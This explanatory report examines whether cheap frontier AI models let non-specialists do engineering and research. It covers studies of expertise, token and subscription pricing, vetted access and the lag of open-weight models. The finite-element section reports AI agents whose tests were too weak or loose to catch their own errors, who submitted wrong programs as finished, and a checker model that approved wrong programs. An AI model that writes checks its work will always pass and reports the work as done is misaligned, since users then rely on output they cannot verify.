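# Cheap frontier AI models and who can do engineering and research

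## What is the claim that cheap AI models open expert work to everyone?

Engineering and research have long required years of specialist training, and people with that training are scarce and expensive to hire. AI models now write working software, analyse data and carry out engineering calculations, sometimes for less than a dollar. Many people in the technology industry conclude that anyone who can describe what they want will be able to do expert work. They usually call this "democratisation".

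These AI models are large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and code and then generate new text or code in response to a written request. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In late 2026, frontier models include models from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which sell access but don't publish the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Other developers publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run.

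Companies sell access to AI models either by subscription, for a fixed monthly fee and usually with a limit on use, or by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one. Tokens the model generates cost more than tokens the customer sends. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, tested 15 models whose prices for a million generated tokens, roughly 750,000 words, ranged from $0.28 for a Chinese open-weight model to $55 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens it uses. In one part of the study, 85 attempts at engineering programs by a single Anthropic model cost $38.54 in total, or about 45 cents each.

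A chat assistant answers questions while the person does the work, but an agent does much of the work itself between instructions. It edits files, runs programs, reads the error messages and tries again. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each user instruction led to around ten actions on average. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

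When an agent handles the "how", a person's background matters differently. A specialist is trained in the kind of work in question and does it regularly. A non-specialist may be highly expert in something else, and may bring domain expertise, which is an understanding of the problem itself rather than skill in programming. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and catches the case it mishandles at month end. Expertise here depends on the task, so the accountant counts as an expert, while a senior software engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner.

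A structural engineer who has never learned to program might want a custom tool to predict how the concrete block under a heavy vibrating machine will move. Until recently, the engineer would have needed a software developer to build it. The London engineering firm HTS hired its first developer in 2021, because the engineer who knew most about coding was moving to New Zealand, and colleagues spent the developer's first morning explaining what structural engineers do. Today the engineer can describe the tool to an AI agent and ask the agent to build it.

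### The argument in four steps

1. The price of a given capability falls.
2. Model output can replace specialist time.
3. People without the training can therefore produce specialist work.
4. Engineering and research then expand, and spread to new people.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, holds the strong version of this claim. In *Three Observations* (2025), he predicted that by 2035 any one person should be able to command the intellectual capacity of everyone in 2025. In *Our principles* (2026), he added that giving everyone easy-to-use AI and plenty of computing power would lead people to new science. He does not think equality follows automatically, and in the 2025 essay he suggested a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI.

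Feng, Damevski and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver* that the word "democratisation" confuses access, the ability to produce code, with control, the ability to inspect, evaluate, maintain and answer for it. They expect control to concentrate among those who own or understand the systems. They draw on a single panel discussion among academics and an industry engineer, so this is more an argument than a finding.

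The labour economist David Autor takes a position between the two camps. *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (Autor, 2024) argues that AI can extend expert work to many more people, provided they already have a foundation of training, but is hazardous for people who have none. Autor wrote before agents were in wide use, and some of the essay's remarks on what models get wrong are now dated, but its historical point holds up better. In 2005 Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the browser company Netscape, said that a 14-year-old in Romania or Bangalore now had all the information and software needed to apply knowledge at will. Autor argues that inequality grew instead, because easy access to information raised the value of people who could decide what to do with it, most of whom were graduates.

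The fall in price is the best-established step in the argument. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the cost of reaching a fixed score on standard tests fell roughly five- to tenfold a year, even as the newest models became more expensive to run. Work that always needs the newest model would count against this step, because a price cut on last year's models doesn't help if the engineer's tool is just beyond what those models can do.

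Whether model output replaces specialist time is harder to establish, because the hours saved on writing may be spent on specifying the task and checking and repairing the output. "Workslop" is already a common name for AI output that looks complete but is poor. Fortune (2025) reported Altman's story of a coding task that would once have taken an expert days and that AI finished in five minutes. The story leaves out how long it took to set the task and check the answer. If total specialist hours, from the first request to a usable result, do not fall, model output has not replaced specialist time.

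Most of the disagreement is about whether the third step follows. A model may save a specialist days of work because the specialist knows what to ask for and notices when the answer is wrong, in which case non-specialists would not get the same saving. Autor compares this to a pneumatic nail gun, which saves a roofer time but is likely to injure a home hobbyist. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found that experts broke problems down, investigated assumptions and steered the agent more often than novices did. If trained people got better results than untrained people using the same model on the same task, and the gap persisted as models improved, that would count against the third step.

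Anthropic's records partly support the claim. In sessions that produced code, people outside software occupations reached what the company calls verified success 29% of the time, against 34% for people in software. A session counts as a verified success when a model judges that the user got what they wanted and there is hard evidence, such as passing tests. But users whom the model rated as novices at their task succeeded by this measure in only 15% of sessions, against 28 to 33% for those rated intermediate or better. These figures suggest that the structural engineer has a fair chance of success, while someone who knows nothing about structures has a poor one. Anthropic sells the product and its own model did the rating, so the direction of the gaps is more reliable than their size. The company says it would change its interpretation if the advantage of expertise shrank, because that would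 suggest that models had begun to supply the judgement that users now bring.

The final step contains two predictions, that engineering will expand and that it will spread to new people, and either could be true without the other. The same specialists could simply do more, or many newcomers could make things that nobody used. A rise in the amount of code or the number of papers therefore proves little. Strong evidence against the step would be a flat count of working products and confirmed results, or an unchanged mix of people behind them. Anthropic could not see whether anyone went on to use the code from its sessions. Anecdotes of spread are easy to find, though. *They are vibecoding in the field* (fig.blue, 2026) describes field workers at a conference of reef conservationists in December 2026 who were using agents to build systems for tracking the health of corals. Most of them had never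 written a line of code.

### Three things "democratised" can mean

The word covers three achievements of very different difficulty, and evidence for the easiest often serves as evidence for the others.

The easiest is completing one expert task. In *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026), a study of system administrators (the people who keep an organisation's computers running), one participant used AI to build data dashboards in half a day, a job business analysts usually do. The reef workers' coral trackers and Altman's five-minute coding task are the same kind of achievement.

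Doing an expert's whole job takes much more. A business analyst also has to decide which figures matter, notice when the underlying data are wrong, and defend the conclusion to a manager. Whole jobs have opened to a wider group before. In Autor's example, nurse practitioners in the United States now diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only physicians could once do. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. They needed a master's degree, a new certification system and a change in the rules of medical practice, which the doctors' lobby fought. Better access to electronic patient records helped, but the records alone would not have let them prescribe.

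Adding new knowledge is harder in a different way, because nobody has the answer yet. Hamdi and colleagues could mark a program right or wrong by comparing it with a correct version. A researcher with a new result has no such version and must show by other means that the result is true, and also that it is new. Altman means this kind of work when he writes of people discovering new science, and a person's success at tasks with known answers is weak evidence that they can do it.

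### What the engineer can and cannot judge

The engineer's tool will probably use finite element analysis, which divides a structure into a mesh of small pieces, writes approximate equations for how each piece deforms, and solves them together. Hamdi and colleagues tested AI models on 17 programming tasks of this kind, some of them about solid bodies moving under changing loads. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, wrote a correct program in 87.1% of attempts without being able to run its code first. But each request specified in detail the physical problem, the numerical method, the data layout and, where it mattered, the solver settings. The structural engineer could describe the physical problem, but much of the rest requires separate expertise, and the agent would have to make those choices itself.

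Much depends on the engineer. Lockhart (2026), in *Calculation models*, a guide from Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers, traces many structural failures to unexamined assumptions, such as a neglected boundary condition (how the structure is held at its edges). The engineer can examine those assumptions without reading any code. The engineer can also give the tool a simple block whose movement a hand calculation predicts, check that the forces at the supports add up to the load, and look at a drawing of the mesh. Some errors are immediately visible in the drawing. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one script from GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, left out nodes, the points where the parts of a frame connect, leaving the model of the structure incomplete.

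Other errors survive every check of this sort. One of the OpenAI models that Hamdi and colleagues studied tested its program for moving solids only on a perfect cube. The program passed, then gave wrong answers on a mesh of distorted shapes, which a real foundation with sloping sides may need. An engineer who tried the tool on a rectangular block would have seen nothing wrong. Another model's tests allowed an error larger than the movement the program was supposed to predict, so a result of no movement would have passed. A third model misread a material parameter and built the same mistake into its tests. A structural engineer might well spot that mistake in a written report, but this engineer cannot read the code that contains it. Across 249 wrong programs that agents had submitted as finished, the tests covered too few situations in 73.1% of cases and shared an error with the program in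 28.5%.

Being able to tell a correct program from a wrong one has measurable value. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 worked as an agent, the chance that at least one of three attempts was correct was 96.5%, and the chance that all three were correct was 77.1%. An engineer who could recognise a correct program among the three would succeed at close to the first rate, rather than at the rate for a single attempt, which lies between the two. A second model can do some of this checking. When one model wrote programs and another tested them, 79 of 85 programs were correct, but the testing model had also approved the six wrong ones.

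Professional rules assume that a human can inspect how a calculation works. The guidance on scripts in the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* series asks the checker to confirm that the mathematics in the code is clear, follow the logs, and test both cases that should work and cases that should fail. An engineer who cannot read code can try zero, negative and absurdly large inputs, but cannot check the code itself. The series' page on language models tells engineers to treat a model as an inexperienced junior and not to rely on one as an independent checker. The page is based partly on what models could do in mid-2025, so its low rating of their calculations is out of date. Its rule that whoever uses a model to produce work is responsible for the result does not depend on how good the models are.

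In practice, the engineer can rely on the tool for structures similar to those already checked by other means, but has no good way to know how far beyond those it stays correct. The engineer also has to maintain the code, which means going back to the agent whenever the design standard changes and then running every check again. A contributor to ICTworks, a site about technology in aid work, had never opened the code-sharing site GitHub before May 2026. After building software with an agent, the contributor warned that anyone who does so takes on the maintenance, the debugging and the security risk.

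## What does expert-level technical output from a model cost?

Each time a structural engineer goes back to an agent because a design standard has changed, the new tokens cost money. The same request can cost about a cent or about a dollar, depending on the model, and a long session with an agent can cost far more.

### The price of a fixed score

Gundlach and colleagues, a group at MIT, measured the falling price of a fixed score and the rising cost of the newest models. They used three standard tests: GPQA-Diamond (very hard science questions), a practice version of AIME (an American mathematics competition), and SWE-bench Verified (repairing real faults in software projects). They took each model's score and token count from results published by the research group Epoch AI. They took prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests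 models and lists what they cost. They multiplied each model's tokens by the lowest price available at the time, and when a price changed they added the model again at its new price. GPQA-Diamond gave them 138 data points from 93 models, but SWE-bench Verified gave only 21 from 19.

They then fitted an equation to each test:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + ε

Price is the cost of running the whole test, t is time in years, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The logit, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), stretches the scale near the top, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 68%. β₁ measures how much more a higher score costs, and β₂ measures how the price changes each year for models with the same score. If β₂ is −1.67, the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, every year, so work that costs $10 today will cost $1.88 in a year.

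Many models are simply bad value, because an earlier model scored higher for less money. Gundlach and colleagues left these out of their main analysis, since a buyer who watches costs would not choose them. The remaining models gave these yearly falls in price:

| Test | Data points | Price falls each year by a factor of | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 53 | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 |
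| AIME (practice version) | 42 | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 |

This is the basis for their summary of a five- to tenfold fall each year. The evidence is weakest for SWE-bench Verified, the test closest to engineering work. Its interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost half, so it is consistent with no fall. Including the bad-value models shrinks the yearly falls to 3.8-, 7.0- and 1.6-fold.

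Better algorithms account for about a threefold fall in price each year. "Algorithms" here covers anything that lets a model do the same task with less computation, such as training a small model on a larger one's output. Gundlach and colleagues based this estimate only on open-weight models, because any company can sell access to them, so competition should keep the price close to the cost of the computing. Prices for good-value open-weight models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA-Diamond and 4.7 on AIME. Hardware gets about 30% cheaper each year for the same performance, and dividing out that saving leaves 3.2 and 3.3. This estimate also depends heavily on which models are included. When they included every open-weight model, the AIME figure dropped to 1.9 and the GPQA-Diamond figure to 0.85, which means a slight rise in price.

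Epoch AI had earlier estimated that prices were falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, and Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for the difference. They compared the price of finishing a test, while Epoch AI compared the price of a token. Recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, so they use many more tokens, and the price of finishing a test falls more slowly than the price of a token. Epoch AI's data also began in April 2023, when prices may have been falling unusually fast, and covered almost ten times fewer models per test. Both found that prices fall fastest for the best performance. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA-Diamond score, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest group and only 1.7 in the lowest.

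### Why the newest models cost more

Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the model that held the record on each test, and the cost of running it rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The cost of reaching a fixed score can fall at the same time because the record keeps rising. In their example, the price of running a model falls tenfold, but a score one percentage point higher takes a hundred times as much computation, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did. Only five to seven models set records on each test, so the range of 3 to 18 is rough.

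Some of the progress among the top models therefore comes from spending more. On GPQA-Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test constant. Spending mattered much less in mathematics and software, possibly because developers improved those skills through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which does not make a model more expensive to run. On AIME, a mathematics test, a model that cost $0.10 to test reached roughly the score that one that cost $1.00 to test had reached only about three months earlier.

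Their data end in November 2025. For 2026, the best guide is the cost per task, a measure that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in June. It is the total cost of running a model through the company's Intelligence Index, a collection of tests that now emphasises tasks for agents, divided by the number of tasks. In June, the most expensive model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 60 at $3.25 a task. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 at $0.04 a task.

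The price of scores just below the top then fell quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came within a point of Claude Fable 5 at $1.04 a task, well under half the cost. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol, which Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts on a par with GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only two and a half months earlier.

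Prices at the top of the range rose for much of the year. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all raised token prices on newer models, and that Google's supposedly economical Flash model cost more to run through the index than the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. In September, Anthropic made a 75% cut to the price of text that a model reads repeatedly. Its new leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, still cost 20% more per task than Claude Fable 5, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026).

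Costs per task are comparable only within one version of the index, because they depend on the length and difficulty of the tasks as well as on the model. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 at its release. For a later version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a score of 50 and a cost of $10.85 per task, over three times the highest cost in June.

### List prices and one bill

Most of the prices below for input (what the customer sends) and output (what the model generates) come from Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks list prices on his weblog. Google had scheduled its discount on Gemini 4 Carbon to end on 30 November 2026, so the table gives the full price, which is double the discounted one. The last column shows the cost of sending 60,000 tokens and receiving 12,000.

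| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Muse Ember (Meta) | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.012 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 | $5 | $0.12 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | $2 | $10 | $0.24 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $15 | $0.36 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $0.96 |

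Suppose the structural engineer sends 60,000 tokens (about 45,000 words) of design notes, extracts from the standard and existing code, and the model returns 12,000 tokens, roughly a thousand lines of Python. At the lowest price, the input costs 0.06 × $0.10 = $0.006 and the output costs 0.012 × $0.50 = $0.006, a total of 1.2 cents. At the highest price, the input and output cost 48 cents each, a total of 96 cents, which is 80 times as much.

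Two models rarely use the same number of tokens on the same task. Most current models reason at length before they answer, and the customer pays for the reasoning as output. Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 11.55 cents at its "high" effort setting and 88.71 cents at "max". GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same list price, $10 and $50, but running the whole index cost $5,324 on GPT-6 Astra and $13,129 on Claude Fable 5.1, according to an Artificial Analysis chart that Willison reproduces.

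Companies can also change what users pay without changing the headline price. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, it changed how the model divides text into tokens, and Willison found that the same English document came to 1.42 times as many tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times its headline price once a request passes 100,000 tokens, which an engineer could easily do by sending a whole design standard.

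### What a long agent run costs

At every step, an agent sends the model the whole record of its session, including each file it has opened and each error message. Rereading that record soon costs more than writing anything new.

Suppose the engineer's agent starts with the same 60,000 tokens and takes 50 steps. Each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, of which the model writes 500 and the rest comes from files and test results. Over the session, the model writes 25,000 tokens but reads 5.45 million. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list price, the reading would cost $43.60 and the writing $1. A 100-step run would require almost three times as much reading, because the model rereads the growing record at each step.

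Companies reduce this cost with caching, storing text the model has already processed and charging much less to reuse it. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $8 per million tokens for new input, 25% more when it first stores that input, and $0.40 for cached input. With caching, the 50-step run costs about $4.70 ($1.58 for new text, $2.12 for rereading and $1 for output), which is about five times the 96 cents the job cost as a single request. On GPT-6 Luna, the run costs about 8.5 cents.

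Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model read 1.68 billion tokens and wrote 54.3 million, about 31 read for every one written, when run through Artificial Analysis' index. On the day Claude Fable 5 came out, one of Willison's sessions used 55.9 million tokens and cost $74.06. Caching saved Willison $516.62 that day. A new test version of Willison's software library sqlite-utils, mostly written by Claude Fable 5, cost about $149.

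Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) puts the average cost of a coding-agent task at $6.86 with Gemini 4 Neon, $12.61 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $15.47 with Claude Fable 5.2. Their scores differed by only a point, so a buyer who picks the best-known model can pay more than twice as much for about the same result. Longer office tasks, some involving thousands of files, cost $17.79 each with Claude Opus 5 and $22.30 with Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

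### Compared with a specialist's pay

Uber limits its employees to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, a cap it set after spending its entire 2026 AI budget in four months. Willison compared the cap with the median pay of Uber's software engineers in the United States, $330,000 a year. An engineer who used two tools up to the cap would cost the company $36,000 a year in tokens, about 11% of that pay.

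At 2,000 working hours a year, $330,000 comes to $165 an hour. At that rate, the 50-step run on GPT-6.2 Astra costs less than an engineer earns in two minutes, and Willison's $74 session costs what an engineer earns in 27 minutes. If that session saved half an hour of work, it paid for itself. But few engineers earn as much as Uber's. For one who earns $33,000 a year, the same session costs four and a half hours' pay, and a $15.47 coding task costs almost an hour's. Cheap models therefore matter most to lower-paid engineers, the people the democratisation claim is about.

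The comparison also leaves out failed attempts and human time. If half of all attempts fail, each correct program costs twice as much, provided someone can tell which ones are correct. If an engineer paid $165 an hour spends an hour checking the output of a $4.70 run, the tokens make up less than 3% of the total cost. In that case, a better model is worth paying for if it saves even a few minutes of checking.

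Token costs matter more in work that nobody would pay a specialist to do, or that a company repeats thousands of times. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that many tasks are already not worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2. Their newsletter, SemiAnalysis, limits its own test to fields where the most capable models are likely to have the greatest effect, such as chip design and biology. The structural engineer, who needs one tool and will use it for years, can afford almost any model in the table.

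### Discounts and real savings

A price can fall because the service has become cheaper to provide, or because the seller accepts less profit or even a loss. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20. It credited another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had helped rewrite the software that runs OpenAI's models and so cut the cost of serving them by 20%. A 20% saving alone would justify a much smaller price cut. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, reproduces an OpenAI chart and points out that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro at the old price. Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) also mentions cheaper Chinese rivals and customers growing wary of their bills.

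DeepSeek had cut the price of V4 Pro by 75% in May. An unnamed industry insider quoted in Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) said its prices were close to the cost of electricity alone. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, so this is weak evidence. If the insider is right, DeepSeek's prices leave almost nothing for chips or staff, and it could not keep them that low for long without outside help.

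Open-weight models offer a better check on whether prices reflect costs, because other companies can sell the same model. Seven companies were soon offering Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 and $15. They would find that price hard to sustain if it were far below cost. Moonshot could still be making a comfortable profit, because the licence requires larger hosting companies to reach an agreement with it first.

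Some low prices come with conditions. Meta charges $1.25 and $4.25 for its model Muse Spark 1.2, but only $0.10 and $0.20 to customers who let it use their data to improve its products. An engineering firm with confidential designs could not accept those terms.

The results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that most of the long-run fall in prices reflects lower costs rather than lower profits. Open-weight models leave sellers less room for profit, yet their prices still fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. If every price in the table doubled tomorrow, a fall at that rate would cancel the increase in under six months. On AIME, prices across all models fell faster, by a factor of 11.7 a year. Part of that gap probably came from sellers of closed models giving up profit, which they can't do indefinitely.

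Subscriptions offer the deepest discounts. In June 2026, Willison was using about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each of Anthropic and OpenAI and paying each company $100. Those subsidised plans were no longer open to companies the size of Uber.

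## Who can get the strongest models?

Subscriptions are still the main way consumers and small businesses pay for AI, according to *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026). The free and cheapest plans don't include the strongest models.

### Free plans, subscriptions and tokens

Anthropic's free plan offers Sonnet and Haiku, its medium and small models. It doesn't include Opus, Fable or the coding agent Claude Code, so a structural engineer on the free plan can ask questions but can't have Claude Code build a tool. The Pro plan adds Opus and Claude Code. Anthropic also lists Fable 5.2 as available to Pro subscribers, but they have to buy extra usage credits to use it. Subscribers to the larger Max and Ultra plans can use up to half their weekly allowance on Fable.

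OpenAI's best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is easier to get. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that Plus subscribers could use it in OpenAI's coding and office tools from the day of release. In January 2026, Plus cost $20 a month, and the Go plan, which offers more use of a lighter model, cost $8. The table compares these prices with the yearly pay of two engineers, one earning $33,000 and the other $5,000.

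| Plan | Monthly price | Includes GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | Share of $33,000 | Share of $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Go | $8 | No | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | Yes | 0.7% | 4.8% |
| Claude Max, ChatGPT Pro 100 | $100 | Yes | 3.6% | 24% |
| ChatGPT Pro 200 | $200 | Yes | 7.3% | 48% |
| ChatGPT Pro 500 | $500 | Yes, with a faster version | 18% | 120% |

OpenAI adjusts the price of its Go plan to local incomes or currencies in some markets. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* rules out standard discounts for individuals, though some nonprofit organisations can get them. The engineer on $5,000 can afford Plus but none of the plans above it.

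Subscribers also have little control over what their money buys. OpenAI stopped selling its $200 plan to new customers on 10 September 2026 because of high demand for GPT-6 Astra (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*). It reopened the plan three weeks later with about half the previous allowance, measured in dollars of tokens. OpenAI argued that cheaper models and the end of a five-hour cap would make up for the cut. Existing subscribers kept the old allowance only until 29 October (OpenAI, *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*). Megalaa and colleagues think companies subsidize these plans heavily to win customers. If they are right, the allowances could shrink again once the companies have enough customers.

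Someone who uses a model only occasionally may do better paying by the token, which gives access to every model on general sale, including Claude Fable 5.2. At about $4.70 each, $100 would pay for 21 runs like the earlier 50-step one on GPT-6.2 Astra, which is probably enough to build the foundation tool and repair it several times. The engineer would need a payment card and some patience with the setup.

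### Approved users

Some capabilities aren't sold to the general public at any price. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to everyone but limits a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to customers it has approved. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the previous version's customers as vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

When Fable's safeguards flag a request about cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model usually answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that this is because people could misuse Fable to launch wide-reaching cyberattacks or build biological weapons. Security teams and life scientists can apply to Anthropic's verification programmes for looser limits.

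Most engineers lose almost nothing from these restrictions. On a test of agents doing scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. People who work in the restricted fields can lose a lot, and the filters also catch harmless work. Anthropic had to revise the biology safeguards on an earlier version, Fable 5, to reduce false alarms. OpenAI also accepts that its stricter cybersecurity safeguards may hold back some legitimate security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

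One objection is that approval schemes favour established institutions. A university laboratory or an established security company has a track record, an institutional address and staff to fill in the forms. An amateur who wants to study a protein has none of these, even though cheap models were supposed to open research to amateurs. The company selling the model also decides who qualifies.

But a filter can't read intentions. A request from a curious beginner may look identical to one from an attacker, and the obvious way to tell them apart is some evidence of who is asking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot AI, the Chinese challenger that makes the Kimi models, deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks on software before publishing the weights. Moonshot had no market lead to defend, and the change made its product worse at something customers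 might want. This is decent evidence that the concern about misuse is sincere and that the limits don't simply protect market leaders, but a sincere rule can still shut out amateurs. For now, the objection is strong in biology and security and very weak in structural engineering.

### Models inside the laboratories

Developers have access to every model before anyone can buy it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first and to paying customers over the following days. At the launch, OpenAI announced that Astra had already helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics, so it was being used for research before the public had access.

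Outsiders can't work out the length of this head start from release dates. A laboratory may use a model for months and then sell it, sell only a weaker version, or never sell it. Subscribers who pay $500 a month therefore get the best model on sale, but a laboratory may be using a stronger one.

### How far behind open-weight models are

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. Anthropic's Fable 5 became unavailable in 2026, and the company apologised and later restored it. A firm running its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't face that risk, and nobody can halve its usage allowance. It can also keep its designs private, while Anthropic by default stores what customers send to Fable for 30 days for safety monitoring.

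Open-weight models reach a given level of capability later than closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag with the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, which keeps one scale over time. For each open-weight model, it counts the days since a closed model on public sale first scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days by 3 December.

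The lag grew by 29 days in that time because nobody had published a better open-weight model. It grows by a day every day until somebody does, then drops. The best comparison is between lags on release day, and those show no steady narrowing:

| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
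| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 days |

Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind by 3 December. An organisation that won't use a Chinese model therefore has to wait about three months longer than one that will.

Other methods give delays longer than three months. Using its own index, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026, a gap it compares to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* drew on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. Developers can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide to unfamiliar work.

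The gap in scores can also widen quickly. When Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its main index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Newer closed models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had come out in between.

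Whether a delay of a few months matters depends on the job. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches the overall score of Claude Fable 5.1, the best model in the finite element tests by Hamdi and colleagues. This suggests that the structural engineer could manage with an open-weight model, though it doesn't prove that the two models are equally good at finite elements. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, the cost of a task falls dramatically once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. People working on those new tasks will keep paying for closed models.

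The same delay applies to dangerous skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. A company that runs a closed model can check each request and refuse it. Nobody can do that for a model on someone else's computer, so Moonshot had to weaken Kimi's hacking ability before release. Restrictions on closed models therefore delay the spread of such skills, for a time that depends partly on what developers of open-weight models choose to publish.

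### The hardware for a model of this size

Kimi K3.1 Pro is free to download, but very few people own a computer that could run it. Maier infers that Moonshot started from its earlier model, Kimi K3, and mainly changed the later stages of training, so the two should need similar hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for any one token, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). This reduces the computation for each token but doesn't reduce the memory needed by much, because different tokens may need different parameters, so all of them have to be quickly accessible.

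The published file is 1.56 terabytes, about 49 times the memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, recommends eight Nvidia B300 chips or eight AMD MI355X chips as the easiest setup. Each chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so eight hold 2.3 terabytes, which leaves about 0.7 terabytes for the text the model is working on. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, which makes sense for a company serving many customers at once.

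Renting is quicker than buying. Hyperstack, a company that rents out such chips, had Kimi K3 answering requests on 28 July 2026, a day after the weights came out, and eleven minutes after starting the software. The price is harder to judge, but tests by SemiAnalysis allow a rough estimate. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* puts the speed at 6,083 tokens a second for each chip and the cost at $0.10 per million tokens:

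6,083 tokens × 3,600 seconds ≈ 21.9 million tokens an hour

21.9 × $0.10 ≈ $2.19 an hour for each chip

Eight chips would then cost about $17.50 an hour, or $12,600 for a month of continuous use. SemiAnalysis assumed the costs of the largest cloud companies, so a small customer would pay more.

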